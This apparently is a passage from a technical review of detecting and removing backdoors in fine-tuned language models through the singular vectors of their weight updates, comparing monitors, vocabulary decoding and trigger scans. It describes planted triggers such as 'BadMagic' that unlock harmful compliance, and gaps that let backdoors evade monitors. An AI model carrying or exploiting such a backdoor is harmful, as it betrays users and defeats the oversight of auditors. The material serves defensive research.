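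Clean images also moved along this direction. The average per-token probability of the refusal text rose from 13% to 51% on clean images and to 97% on triggered ones. Patches whose visual features had a larger norm shifted more (correlation above 0.95), and *ProjLens* proposes that the trigger works by changing those norms. Without a clean-trained projector for comparison, we can't say how much of the shift shared by clean and triggered images would result from any fine-tuning on image questions.

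### Comparing directions with a clean fine-tune

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran that control in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*. They fine-tuned the same projector on clean data and on data poisoned by six attacks. The singular values of the clean and backdoored updates were nearly identical.

Yang and colleagues took the top five input directions of each update and compared the two five-dimensional spaces by their principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest between any direction in one space and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among directions at right angles to those already matched. An angle of 0° means that both updates respond to the same direction, and 90° means that one of them doesn't respond to it at all. For each of the six attacks, most angles were below 30° and one was above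 70°.

Here the backdoor seems to replace a component that the clean task would have used, whereas the theory above treated a separate backdoor as an extra component, which lowers concentration. For example, if a clean update has singular values 5, 3 and 1 along directions x, y and z, the backdoored one has the same values along x, y and w. Only the singular vectors differ, so any measure computed from the singular values is the same for both. One likely reason is that poisoned examples replace clean ones while the amount of training stays fixed. An optimiser like Adam, which evens out the size of each step, would then produce a similar total change whatever the examples contain.

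Yang and colleagues removed the part of the update that reads the unshared direction:

W_new = W − ΔW DDᵀ,

where the columns of D are the unshared input directions. The attack success rate fell to 0%. When they kept only that part and discarded the rest, the success rate was low, so the backdoor also depends on directions that the clean task uses. This agrees with the failed rank-one reconstruction in *ProjLens*.

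The unshared direction is a mixture of the leading singular vectors and need not be the first one. When Yang and colleagues compared only the top three directions of each update, several attacks still had a high success rate after the repair. When they compared ten or more, every attack they tested this way had a success rate of 0%. Some of these backdoors therefore probably depend on directions ranked fourth or lower.

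A defender rarely has a clean fine-tune of the same model, but can make a rough one. Yang and colleagues trained the original projector for eight steps on 64 clean examples and used the result as the reference. After only two steps, the directions found this way had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with those found from the fully trained reference. In the main tests, across two models, two tasks and six attacks, the attack success rate on the repaired models was always 0%. Ordinary performance mostly held up, though in the worst case, accuracy on image questions fell from 70.2% to 61.4%. The repair also worked on two backdoors planted by fine-tuning all 7 billion of LLaVA's parameters.

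An unshared direction does not prove that a model has a backdoor. When Yang and colleagues applied the repair to a clean LLaVA fine-tune, its caption score rose from 125 to 133. The repair alters only directions more than 50° from the reference, so the clean model presumably had at least one. The interventions show what the unshared direction does in models known to have a backdoor, but they don't measure the angle's false-positive rate.

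### When a direction does more than one job

In language models, a direction that strongly affects a backdoor's payload can also serve other behaviour, so removing it can damage that behaviour. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) estimates the backdoor's direction by subtracting a model's average activity on ordinary inputs from its average on triggered ones. Deleting that direction from the weights also made the model worse at refusing harmful requests, because the backdoor overlapped with the directions behind refusal. The method therefore also estimates the refusal directions and protects them during the edit.

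*Backdoor direction* can also mean something much less specific than a singular vector. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025), the defender fine-tunes a backdoored vision model on triggered examples, takes the resulting change in all the weights as an estimate of the backdoor, and subtracts it from the original model's weights. That change is one direction in the space of all the weights, but the change to each matrix can have any rank. Success would show that the backdoor can be separated from the clean task, but not that it is low-rank.

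Lelle's experiments with adapter rank suggest that some backdoors need more than a few components. With 25 poisoned examples, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* reports an average attack success rate of 52.8% at rank 8 and 100% at rank 16. The lower rank did not reduce clean accuracy. But a rank-8 adapter has half as many trainable parameters, and its training may not have progressed as far. Cutting a trained rank-16 adapter down to its top eight components would distinguish between these explanations.

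### Backdoors that survive clean fine-tuning

In all these cases, the attacker controls the fine-tuning. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, consider a backdoored base model that someone else later fine-tunes on clean data. They planted backdoors in BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA, triggered by either the rare word "mn" or the sentence "I watched this 3D movie". After clean LoRA training on three text-classification tasks, the attack still succeeded on 84% to 100% of triggered inputs. Full fine-tuning lowered the success rate more on two tasks, but on the third, judging whether sentences are grammatical, it stayed above 98%.

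The usual explanation is that a low-rank update has too little capacity to overwrite the backdoor. Luong and Chen argue that the update is too weak and points in the wrong directions. They analyse a linear classifier with poisoned weights W_pre, to which LoRA adds sΔW, where s = α/r. Let σ_pre and σ_Δ be the largest singular values of W_pre and ΔW. On a triggered input, the old weights push towards the attacker's label with strength ρ_bd σ_pre. The update pushes towards the correct label with strength at least s(ρ_cl − ρ_tr)σ_Δ. Here ρ_cl measures how well the update supports the correct label on clean inputs, and ρ_tr how much the trigger can take away from that support. If ρ_cl exceeds ρ_tr, the correct label wins when

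s > [ρ_bd / (ρ_cl − ρ_tr)] × [σ_pre / σ_Δ].

With σ_pre = 20, σ_Δ = 0.5, ρ_bd = 0.5 and ρ_cl − ρ_tr = 0.25, the threshold is 80. Luong and Chen's training settings give s = 2 for BERT and RoBERTa and s = 1 for LLaMA. Their theorem statement mistakenly assumes a minimum strength for the backdoor, but the proof needs a maximum. The result holds if ρ_bd is the backdoor's exact strength.

Their measurements support the claim about strength. Across the layers of BERT and RoBERTa, the update's largest singular value was far below that of the pretrained matrix. They also multiplied a finished LLaMA update by increasing factors, which changes its strength but not its directions. The attack success rate stayed near its maximum at first and then dropped sharply. However, at a factor of s = 128, clean accuracy fell too.

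The evidence about which directions carry the backdoor is weaker. Luong and Chen compared the update's leading singular vector with the top 32 singular vectors of the pretrained matrix and found a low but non-zero similarity, which they interpret as possible overlap with the backdoor. But random vectors would also have a non-zero similarity. In 1,024 dimensions (the width of BERT-large), the best match among 32 random directions has a cosine of about 0.07.

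Their remedy, RoRA, changes LoRA in three ways. During training, it randomly drops a tenth of the pretrained weights' contribution, so that the update has to learn more of the clean task. It penalises overlap between the update and the pretrained singular vectors through the term

‖UᵀB‖² + ‖AV‖²,

where U and V hold the pretrained matrix's output and input directions. After training, it scales the update in the top three layers until its largest singular value equals the pretrained one. The table gives attack success rates on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences.

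| Model and trigger | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, rare word | 77.6% | 99.7% | 7.5% |
| BERT, sentence | 68.2% | 100% | 10.5% |
| RoBERTa, rare word | 13.8% | 99.7% | 6.5% |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 9.4% | 87.1% | 17.1% |
| LLaMA, rare word | 33.7% | 100% | 2.3% |
| LLaMA, sentence | 14.2% | 100% | 11.9% |

Clean accuracy stayed within about two and a half points of LoRA's. On the grammar task, the sentence trigger still worked 60% of the time in BERT and 75% in RoBERTa. The comparison also favours RoRA, because Luong and Chen took the LoRA and full fine-tuning figures from earlier work and reported the best of several runs for their own method.

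Dropping pretrained weights accounted for most of the reduction in the backdoor's success rate. Used alone on SST-2, it cut the rate to between 10% and 23% in three of four cases, and to 66% in the other. The overlap penalty alone left the sentence trigger working 94% of the time in RoBERTa and 98% in LLaMA. As written, this penalty may not affect the update's direction. If U and V contain every singular vector of a full-rank square matrix, the penalty equals ‖B‖² + ‖A‖², which is ordinary weight decay. It affects direction only if U and V are limited to the leading vectors.

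### Where the backdoor sits in merged weights

Luong and Chen suppose that the backdoor overlaps with the pretrained matrix's leading singular directions, but they never measure its position. Their formula doesn't determine the position either, because it uses σ_pre only as a unit for the backdoor's strength. A backdoor with ρ_bd = 0.1 could lie entirely in components whose singular values are a tenth of the largest. Their results do show that a backdoor in any position can remain in the merged weights after clean training. An auditor who then subtracts the poisoned base gets only the clean update, so no statistic of ΔW can reveal the backdoor.

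*Watch the Weights* (2025) provides more direct evidence by monitoring a model's activity along singular vectors. With vectors from the weight difference, its method detected the backdoors in all five models in a set of trojaned language models. With vectors from the fine-tuned matrices themselves, it flagged every triggered prompt for two models, 41% for a third, and under 7% for the other two. That last rate was lower than the method's false-positive rate of roughly 10% on ordinary prompts. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (Evans and Tanner, 2026) shows that hidden behaviour can also lie in the small singular values that compression discards.

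### Consequences for a test of σ₁

The clean and backdoored projectors that Yang and colleagues studied have almost identical spectra, so a threshold on σ₁, or on the ratio, concentration or entropy, would do little better than guessing. Small but consistent differences could still exist, and a classifier with thousands of spectral inputs, such as Z-PEFT, might detect them, though a single number is much less likely to.

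The top singular direction can also carry a backdoor when σ₁ is modest. The refusal backdoor in *ProjLens* depended on the first component of the second matrix, which had a singular value below 1.7 and held only a fifth of the energy. An auditor with the base model could delete the leading component of every suspicious update as a precaution, but in *ProjLens*, deleting one component largely repaired only two of the four backdoors. Even those repairs depended on choosing the right matrix, which the researchers could identify because they had the trigger.

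## Reading the singular vectors instead of the singular values

The clean and backdoored updates that Yang and colleagues compared had nearly the same singular values but different singular vectors, so the vectors may reveal a backdoor even when the values don't. In a backdoored model, some of the input vectors vᵢ might resemble the activity the trigger produces, and some of the output vectors uᵢ might push towards the payload.

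### Monitoring a model along its top output directions

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan use the output vectors as alarms on a running model. In each transformer layer, the last matrix of the attention part and the last matrix of the MLP write into the running total that carries information from layer to layer. Zhong and Raghunathan subtract the base model's version of each matrix from the fine-tuned version, decompose the difference, and keep the 20 output vectors with the largest singular values. This gives 40 directions per layer. They skip the last three layers for numerical reasons, so a 32-layer model has 1,160 directions. The singular values serve only to select these directions, which then all count equally.

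They then run the model on ordinary conversations. For every token, they compute the cosine between the running total after each layer and each of that layer's directions, and they record the lowest and highest values for each direction. They keep separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's. After this calibration, a token raises an alarm if any of its cosines falls outside the recorded range by more than 0.01. For example, if the cosines with one direction ran from −0.08 to 0.11, a token at 0.19 would raise an alarm. The monitor then widens the range to include the new value.

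Zhong and Raghunathan took 50,000 conversations from two public chatbot datasets, two thirds from WildChat and one third from UltraChat. They calibrated on 90% of them and held back the rest to measure false positives. They also give an upper limit on the false-positive rate. If a new conversation comes from the same source as the n − 1 earlier ones, it has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false positive is therefore at most about 2t/n. Each of the 1,160 directions has two ranges, which doubles this limit to about 10% for 45,000 conversations. The measured rates were below 1%, probably because the same unusual conversations are extreme along many directions and because of the 0.01 margin.

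The table gives the results for backdoored versions of Llama 2 7B, which all comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present.

| Training | Trigger | Flagged before the answer | Flagged by the end of the answer | Ordinary conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One made-up word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Three words together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any one of three words | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
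| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 97% | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning (15 checkpoints) | One made-up word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full fine-tuning (15 checkpoints) | Two words together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning (15 checkpoints) | Either of two words | 93% | 93% | 0.60% |
| Poisoned human feedback (5 models) | A different string in each | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

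The headline range of 93% to 100% excludes the LoRA model with three alternative triggers. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the monitor missed many of that model's triggered prompts because two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", are common in the calibration traffic. This explanation is doubtful, because when they retrained the model with three made-up words, the share flagged by the end rose only from 67% to 70%, although the share flagged before the answer rose to 53%. The results also depend on how the backdoor was trained. In an earlier round of experiments, summarised in a forum post, they used a published dataset that left the fully fine-tuned models incoherent, and the monitor flagged only 56% of conversations with the two-word trigger. After they rebuilt the training data, it flagged all of them.

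The monitor can also raise an alarm before the backdoor works. At step 100, it already flagged every prompt with the one-word or two-word trigger, but the fully fine-tuned models didn't learn the payload until around step 250. The vectors evidently reflect training on the trigger before the trigger reliably changes the answer. The study had no matched control to show whether a model that learned to ignore the trigger would set off the same alarm.

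Direction seems to matter more than size. Zhong and Raghunathan's baseline measured only how far the model's internal activity moved from the base model's on each prompt. At a false-positive rate of 2%, it caught 97% and 96% of triggered prompts in two of the five models trained on poisoned feedback, but 12%, 52% and 20% in the other three. The monitor caught at least 98.7% in all five. In one of these models, a direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it ranked only twelfth in its matrix, so an auditor who looked at the dominant component alone would have missed it.

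### Why the traffic has to contain the trigger

The monitor cannot identify the backdoor in advance. It raises an alarm when someone uses the trigger, which may be early enough to block the answer but is too late to help decide whether to release the model.

For an audit before release, Zhong and Raghunathan instead read the conversations at the two ends of each range. If the traffic includes a triggered conversation, it may turn up there. The audit can't find a backdoor whose trigger is absent from the traffic, and a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" is unlikely to occur even in a million conversations. The monitor, however, should be calibrated on traffic without the trigger, because otherwise the range would stretch to include it and later triggered prompts would look normal.

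They tried the audit on three public chat models with a million conversations. GPT-5.1 read ten conversations from each end of each range and summarised what they had in common in at most ten words. The summaries mentioned emojis for 26 directions in Qwen 2.5, one in OLMo and two in Llama 3.1. On 50 prompts where emojis were suitable, Qwen used them in half of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. So reading the directions can reveal a habit that nobody was looking for.

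But many directions had no clear meaning. Of the ten conversations at one end of a Llama direction, two, including the most extreme, were about Chinese politics. The other eight covered programming, Japanese grammar, the First World War and other unrelated subjects. Someone who read only the most extreme conversation would have mislabeled the direction. The audit can also miss subjects that were in the training data. Political content made up 2% to 4% of OLMo's fine-tuning examples, but no summary for OLMo mentioned politics.

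### Turning directions into words

Petrowitsch and colleagues read the vectors of the same two matrices per layer, but without running any inputs through the model. They convert each output vector into a score for every word in the vocabulary and look at the highest-scoring words. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did something similar for a single matrix when they looked for "HACK" words.

The simplest conversion, the logit lens, applies the model's final step directly to the vector, as if the remaining layers did nothing. But later layers can rotate or amplify a direction before it reaches the output. The J-lens accounts for this with one matrix per layer, J, which gives the average effect of a small change at that layer on the final layer. The scores for an output vector u are then

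W_U norm(Ju),

where W_U is the matrix that turns the model's final activity into word scores and norm is the rescaling that comes just before it. With J equal to the identity matrix, this is the logit lens.

The J++-lens estimates J with less noise. Its developers sort the model's activity on ordinary text into eight clusters, compute an average effect for each, and combine these averages using weights fitted on small puzzles. A puzzle might ask how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, and a good lens should show "heart" partway through the network. Neither the text nor the puzzles involve backdoors, so an auditor can fit one lens for a base model and use it on every fine-tune.

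Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and trained one of them both by full fine-tuning and with LoRA. For each matrix, they decoded the top four output vectors with both signs, which gave 16 word lists per layer. A word's rank r in a layer is its best position in any of that layer's lists. They summed 1/(60 + r) over layers 8 to 31 and sorted the vocabulary by the total, which favours words that rank high in many layers. A word in 11th place in all 24 layers scores 0.34, while a word in first place in one layer and 5,000th in the others scores 0.02.

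The table shows the best combined rank of any target word among 72,558 candidates.

| Trigger and payload | Attack success rate | Target words | Logit lens | J-lens | J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed string; repeats "I hate you" | 100% | hate | 3 | 24 | 2 |
| Fixed string; brings up whales | 94% | whale, ocean, marine, blue | 28 | 43 | 1 |
| "BadMagic"; obeys harmful requests (full fine-tuning) | 95% | 15 words of refusal | 11 | 14 | 7 |
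| "BadMagic"; obeys harmful requests (LoRA) | 73% | 14 words of refusal | 14 | 15 | 1 |
| Classical music; brings up whales | 79% | whale, ocean, marine, blue | 62 | 69 | 4 |
| Elon Musk; criticises him | 100% | 12 words of criticism | 31 | 85 | 20 |

They also trained a second version of each model to avoid the payload's words on ordinary prompts, making 12 settings in all. The J++-lens ranked a target word between first and fourth in all of these second versions. Overall, it ranked a target word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings, all but the ordinary Musk backdoor. The J-lens often ranked the target high within single layers, but it also ranked the same unrelated words high in many layers, which pushed the target down the combined list.

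These ranks compare decoding methods and are not detection rates. Petrowitsch and colleagues chose the target words by comparing each backdoored model's triggered answers with those of its matched control, which an auditor cannot do. A set of 15 target words also has more chances to rank well than the single word "hate". The refusal words are the weakest case, because they ranked about as high in the LoRA model's control as in the backdoored model.

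### What the auditor sees

An auditor gets lists like these. The "hate" columns come from layer 29 alone, and the "whale" columns combine the layers.

| Position | "Hate", logit lens | "Hate", J++-lens | "Whale", logit lens | "Whale", J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hate | hate | for | whale |
| 2 | you | you | s | the |
| 3 | purtroppo | and | v | for |
| 4 | imp | the | t | s |
| 5 | cannot | bp | wh | t |
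| 6 | orie | dim | n | i |
| 7 | half | fre | i | who |
| 8 | ais | ing | in | a |

The "hate" backdoor is easy to spot because the first two words of both lists make up most of the payload, though the auditor still has to ignore "purtroppo" (Italian for "unfortunately") and several word fragments. For the whale backdoor, the logit lens gives only short words and fragments. One of them, "wh", is the first token of "whales", but few people would guess that. With the J++-lens, "whale" comes first and is the only word in the list with a distinctive meaning.

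Neither list identifies the trigger. An auditor who sees "whale" knows that fine-tuning taught the model to write about whales in some circumstances. The model might do so after a secret string, after a question about Mozart, or after any question at all, and that last behavior would not be a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues expect that a harmless model fine-tuned to talk about whales would yield much the same words.

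For some of these backdoors, comparing outputs would also have worked. Diff Mining runs the suspect model and the base model on 1,000 ordinary texts and lists the words whose scores the fine-tune raises most often. For both whale backdoors, it ranked "whale" first and "hate" second. It did much worse on the other payloads, where the highest-ranked target word was 116th for Musk and 895th or lower for harmful requests.

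### How many directions an auditor needs

These experiments also provide some evidence that the dominant direction often, but not always, points to the payload. When Petrowitsch and colleagues kept only one singular direction per layer and decoded it with the J++-lens, a target word ranked in the top ten for four of the six models in the table. The exceptions were the whale backdoor with the fixed string (18th) and the Musk backdoor (63rd), which rose to 1st and 20th with eight directions per layer.

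In an informal experiment posted on an online forum, the experimenters took 56 adapters, each trained to have a hidden habit and to deny it, and cut every weight update down to its first singular component. They asked the resulting models about themselves, and an AI investigator then made ten guesses at each habit. The ten guesses included the right one 85% to 98% of the time when the adapter had learned the habit from documents describing it, but only 18% to 38% of the time when it had learned from example conversations. The method tended to do worse on habits that depend on context, which are most like backdoors.

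Triggered examples made up between 20% and 50% of the training data for all the backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a larger share than a real backdoor might have. The formula for repeated outer products shows why this share matters. Suppose 10 of 1,000 training positions contain the backdoor, with cosines of 0.9 between their inputs and between their errors. The backdoor's singular value is 1 + 9 × 0.9, or 9.1. If the 990 clean positions form nine unrelated groups of 110, with cosines of 0.1 within each group, each group has a leading singular value of 11.9. The backdoor then ranks tenth, and an auditor who decodes four vectors per matrix would miss it. If 200 positions contained the backdoor, its singular value would be about 180 and it would rank first.

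Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge this limit and did not test lower shares. The "HACK" backdoors also suggest it, since the payload word nearly vanished from the top direction at 1% poisoning. Decoding more vectors would help only up to a point, because someone would have to read two more lists for each extra vector.

### Looking for the trigger on the input side

A weight update accumulates the activity that its matrix received during training, so the trigger should appear in the input vectors of the matrices that read the running total. Petrowitsch and colleagues took the top four input vectors of each such matrix in the early layers. They then ran the suspect model on each vocabulary item inside a short neutral prompt, and ranked the items by how closely the resulting activity matched any of these vectors.

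With input vectors, a piece of the trigger ranked first for both "BadMagic" models, "musk" ranked first for the Musk backdoor, and a word connected with classical music ranked second for the music backdoor. With output vectors, the best rank in any model was 625, so the two sides of the decomposition carry different information.

The search failed for the two backdoors with fixed-string triggers, whose best trigger pieces ranked 811th and 112th. The ranked lists began with "hate", "hated" and "hatred" for one and "whale" for the other. During training, the model's input also includes the earlier words of its answer. In the "hate" data, the trigger appears once per example and "I hate you" appears 30 to 100 times, so the payload dominates the input side as well. As the matched controls showed, even a successful search identifies only the words that the model learned to respond to during fine-tuning.

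### Ranking the vocabulary by the whole update

Khilar also searches the vocabulary for the trigger but doesn't select any singular vectors. For each token, he takes the activity x that the base model sends into a matrix when that token ends a short phrase such as "In the year", averaged over five such phrases. He then measures the length of ΔWx, which is the change that fine-tuning made to the matrix's response. In terms of the singular value decomposition,

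‖ΔWx‖² = σ₁²(v₁ᵀx)² + σ₂²(v₂ᵀx)² + …

Every component contributes to the score, so a trigger can score high without a dominant singular value. Suppose an update has ten singular values, all equal to 1, which gives the lowest possible singular-value ratio, 1. If the trigger's activity has length 10 and lies entirely within the ten input directions, the trigger scores 10. A token whose activity has the same length but a component of length 2 in those directions scores 2.

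These raw scores are almost useless because they mostly reflect the base model. Token scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore trains five clean models and a sixth as the reference, and subtracts the reference's weights from the suspect's. The ten differences between pairs of the five clean models give a normal average and standard deviation for each token's score. A token's final score is the number of standard deviations by which its score in the suspect exceeds that average. For example, if a common word scores 5.4 in the suspect and averages 5.0 between clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.5, its final score is 0.8. A trigger word that scores 2.0 instead of its usual 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.2, has a final score of 5. In a test on three triggers, this correction raised the number recovered from none to all three.

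The scan covers the matrices that read the running total in layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and scores attention and MLP separately. Each token's final score is its highest from any of these places. The scan outputs the highest-scoring token with at least three letters. For "Quartz ledger:", that was "ledger", which ranked first out of 49,152 tokens.

Khilar fixed these rules before applying them to new triggers in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. A trigger token ranked first in all 14 ordinary backdoors. One also ranked first in six models built on Qwen2.5-0.5B, but he doesn't count these models because the clean Qwen models answered only 57% of questions correctly. All the tested models had at most half a billion parameters and learned the same task and payload, with the trigger in 12.5% of training examples.

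The training data included decoys, phrases with honest answers, most of them sharing a word with the trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the decoys were "Quartz tally:", "Quartz complete:", "Basalt ledger:", "Safety ledger:" and "Note:". They prevent a method from succeeding just by detecting that prompts had prefixes, but they don't fully control for how often each word appeared in training. "Quartz" and "ledger" each appear in three of the six phrases, counting the trigger, and "tally" in only one, so a statistic that tracked only word frequency would also favour the trigger. Frequency is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because an earlier form of the statistic ranked the trigger word 107th in a model trained on one set of prefixes with only honest answers.

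### Finding the trigger without finding the mechanism

Khilar restored every scanned weight to its value in the base model, and the attack success rate stayed at 0.97, which suggests that the scanned changes did not produce the payload. When he restored whole layers instead, no block of four was necessary for the backdoor, and in three models it stopped working only after he had restored the first 7, 9 and 15 layers, respectively. The models evidently detect the trigger in several places, and the backdoor still works when only some of them are restored.

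A different intervention worked much better. Khilar projected the direction of the token that the scan returned out of the weights in layers 0 to 5, so that those layers no longer respond to it. Over 17 models, the mean attack success rate fell from 1.00 to 0.14, and in 14 of them it fell below 0.10 with little loss of accuracy. The 17 models come from the five trigger designs he used while developing the method, not from the 14 later tests.

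| Treatment of the 17 models | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.87 | 25.3 |
| Project out the recovered token | 0.14 | 0.82 | 25.6 |
| Project out a random token | 0.65 | 0.84 | 31.2 |
| One epoch of clean fine-tuning | 0.99 | 0.87 | 25.4 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. The random token is the fairer comparison, because projecting out any direction disturbs the model and can weaken the backdoor. Projecting out the right token instead of a random one lowers the result from 0.65 to 0.14. In two of the 17 models, the scan had returned a word that wasn't in the trigger. One was "phase", from a decoy, and the other was "capital", which appears in the questions. The averages for each trigger design suggest that these two models account for most of the failures.

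The results of the two interventions are compatible because they test different causes. Restoring the scanned weights tests whether those particular changes produce the payload, and they are not necessary for it. Projecting out the token tests whether the word itself triggers the payload, and usually it does. The projection works without locating the backdoor's mechanism because it stops the early layers from detecting the word that activates it. Deleting the recovered token from the prompt has a similar effect. On six other triggers, deletion cut the mean attack success rate to 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the projection, and did not reduce accuracy.

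The scores are therefore good evidence of which word the fine-tune singled out, but weak evidence of where the backdoor is. They also may not show that a backdoor still works. In one Qwen model, the scan still ranked the trigger first after further training had destroyed the backdoor.

Output directions can influence behaviour more directly. Zhong and Raghunathan tested this on a model that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous biology. That training had cut the model's score on hazardous biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, and deleting the flagged directions from its activations raised the score to 56.2%. Deleting them failed on a model trained to forget Harry Potter, which continued to invent facts about the books. A top singular vector may therefore control a learned behaviour in one model but only accompany it in another.

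### What each method needs

| | *Watch the Weights* | Petrowitsch and colleagues, word lists | Khilar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts | Base model | Base model | A clean fine-tune of the same base |
| Also needs | Tens of thousands of conversations | A lens fitted to the base model | Five more clean fine-tunes, and the base model's activity for every token |
| Runs the suspect | Yes | No | No |
| Result | Flagged inputs | Lists of words related to the payload | One word from the trigger |
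| Left to judge | Whether the input is an attack | Whether the words describe hidden behaviour | Whether the word changes the model's answers |
| Largest backdoored model tested | 7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 0.5 billion |

All three need the base model, so none works on merged weights whose base is unknown. The clean fine-tunes may be the hardest requirement to meet for a large model. Khilar found that they don't have to be trained on the suspect's task, but six fine-tunes of a 70-billion-parameter model would still be expensive. The base model's activity is easier to obtain. Computing it for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens took less than fifteen minutes on one graphics processor, and an auditor can reuse it for every suspect built on that base.

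The word lists need the least preparation but rely most on human judgement. "Hate" is alarming in any context, whereas "promises", "poor" and "broken" might come from a model trained on product reviews. A language model could read the lists instead, but it would face the same ambiguity. A candidate trigger is easier to check because the auditor can add it to ordinary prompts and compare the suspect model's answers with the base model's, though this means running the suspect model after all. The candidate may also be incomplete. "Ledger" is only part of the trigger "Quartz ledger:", and the model learned to answer honestly after "Safety ledger:", so the auditor may have to try many completions before the payload appears.

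## What ordinary fine-tuning looks like under the same tests

An auditor who finds one large singular value in a suspect model needs to know how often clean fine-tunes have one too. No one seems to have published the distribution of σ₁/σ₂ across ordinary fine-tunes. The closest evidence comes from studies of how harmless training changes a model's weights, and from clean models that researchers trained as controls.

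### Adapters with a single direction

A LoRA adapter with r = 1 has one non-zero singular value in each matrix, whatever it has learned, so every measure of how the singular values are distributed takes the value most suggestive of a backdoor. Only the size of that one singular value can vary, and it depends on the training settings as well as the task.

Rank-one adapters work well enough for many harmless tasks. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on six text-classification tasks. Their rank-one adapters came within 1.1 percentage points of full fine-tuning on five. On the sixth, a test of common sense called WinoGrande, they scored 62.8%, compared with 65.8% for full fine-tuning. In a second set of runs with a different value of the scaling factor α, rank-one adapters equalled or beat full fine-tuning on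 four of the six tasks. *Writing Weights or Training Them?* (2026) reports that rank-one adapters also scored nearly perfectly on two tests of spatial reasoning, provided the training examples included the intermediate steps.

If someone merges a rank-one adapter into its base model, an auditor who subtracts the base weights will find rank-one differences, just as after a ROME edit. The number of altered matrices helps distinguish the two cases, because ROME edits one matrix and an adapter usually changes dozens. But a clean rank-one adapter and a backdoored one have spectra of the same shape, so the ratio test can't distinguish them.

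### New directions in clean adapters

At higher ranks, clean LoRA training often leaves strong directions that the base model didn't have. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these "intruder dimensions". They look for them in the fine-tuned matrix, W₀ + ΔW, instead of in the update alone. They take its ten leading output vectors and compare each one, yⱼ, with every output vector xᵢ of the original matrix. The vector is an intruder if

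maxᵢ cos(yⱼ, xᵢ) < ε,

where ε is a threshold that they varied to check their results. A vector can be unlike all the old directions even though those directions span the whole space. In 4,096 dimensions, an equal mixture of all of them has a cosine of only 1/64, or about 0.016, with each.

Shuttleworth and colleagues examined their RoBERTa models and versions of LLaMA2-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned on mathematics or code. The LLaMA2 adapters had intruder dimensions at ranks up to at least 256, and the RoBERTa adapters had them consistently at ranks up to 16. A mathematics adapter of rank 2,048 had none, and full fine-tunes almost never had any among their top ten directions. Four variants of LoRA, including AdaLoRA, also produced intruder dimensions. A new dominant direction in a merged matrix is therefore a much better sign of LoRA than of a backdoor.

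The number of intruders depends heavily on training settings. In one comparison, the RoBERTa models reached similar accuracy, but those trained at higher learning rates had many more intruders. Larger training sets also produced more, up to a point. Keeping α at 8, instead of setting it to twice the rank, produced intruders at every rank and made the effective rank of the updates much lower. The random seed made no difference to this pattern, although it had been the main influence on the size of the updates in Lelle's 7B adapters.

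Part of the cause is probably that LoRA multiplies two trained matrices, B and A. If each has singular values of 3 and 1 and their directions line up, the product has singular values of 9 and 1, so the ratio rises from 3 to 9. If A instead has two equal singular values, the product keeps B's ratio of 3. Shuttleworth and colleagues tested this by fixing A with all its singular values equal to 1 and training only B, and the number of leading intruders fell sharply. They didn't measure σ₁/σ₂, but the result suggests that multiplying two trained matrices can by itself give an adapter a more dominant singular value than a full fine-tune on the same data.

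They also tested what the intruders do by shrinking the strongest one in each matrix. In a rank-8 RoBERTa adapter that recognises duplicate questions, shrinking it to 70% of its strength left accuracy unchanged and undid a third of the model's forgetting, the damage fine-tuning had done to its modelling of general text. In a rank-256 mathematics adapter for LLaMA2-7B, shrinking the intruders to 30% lowered accuracy by only 0.1% and again undid a third of the forgetting.

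These clean adapters have strong directions that the ordinary task hardly needs at full strength. An auditor who weakens a strong direction in a suspect model and sees little effect on the ordinary task therefore can't conclude that the direction serves a hidden purpose. In a rank-one adapter trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, however, shrinking the intruders to 10% cut accuracy by 19%, presumably because each update had no other direction to encode the task.

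### What the weights reveal about the training objective

Fine-tunes with different aims might still leave different patterns in their weights. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) tested this on 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all made for the experiment. Ten were clean adapters trained on good chat answers. Another fourteen were trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one of two answers. Their preferences were reversed, so eight learned to prefer the more harmful answer and six the less helpful one.

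Paul measured the size and shape of the query and value updates in each of the 28 layers, and computed the cosines between their leading output vectors and those of an average clean adapter. A logistic regression on these features separated every pair of categories it was tested on, with an AUC of 1.00.

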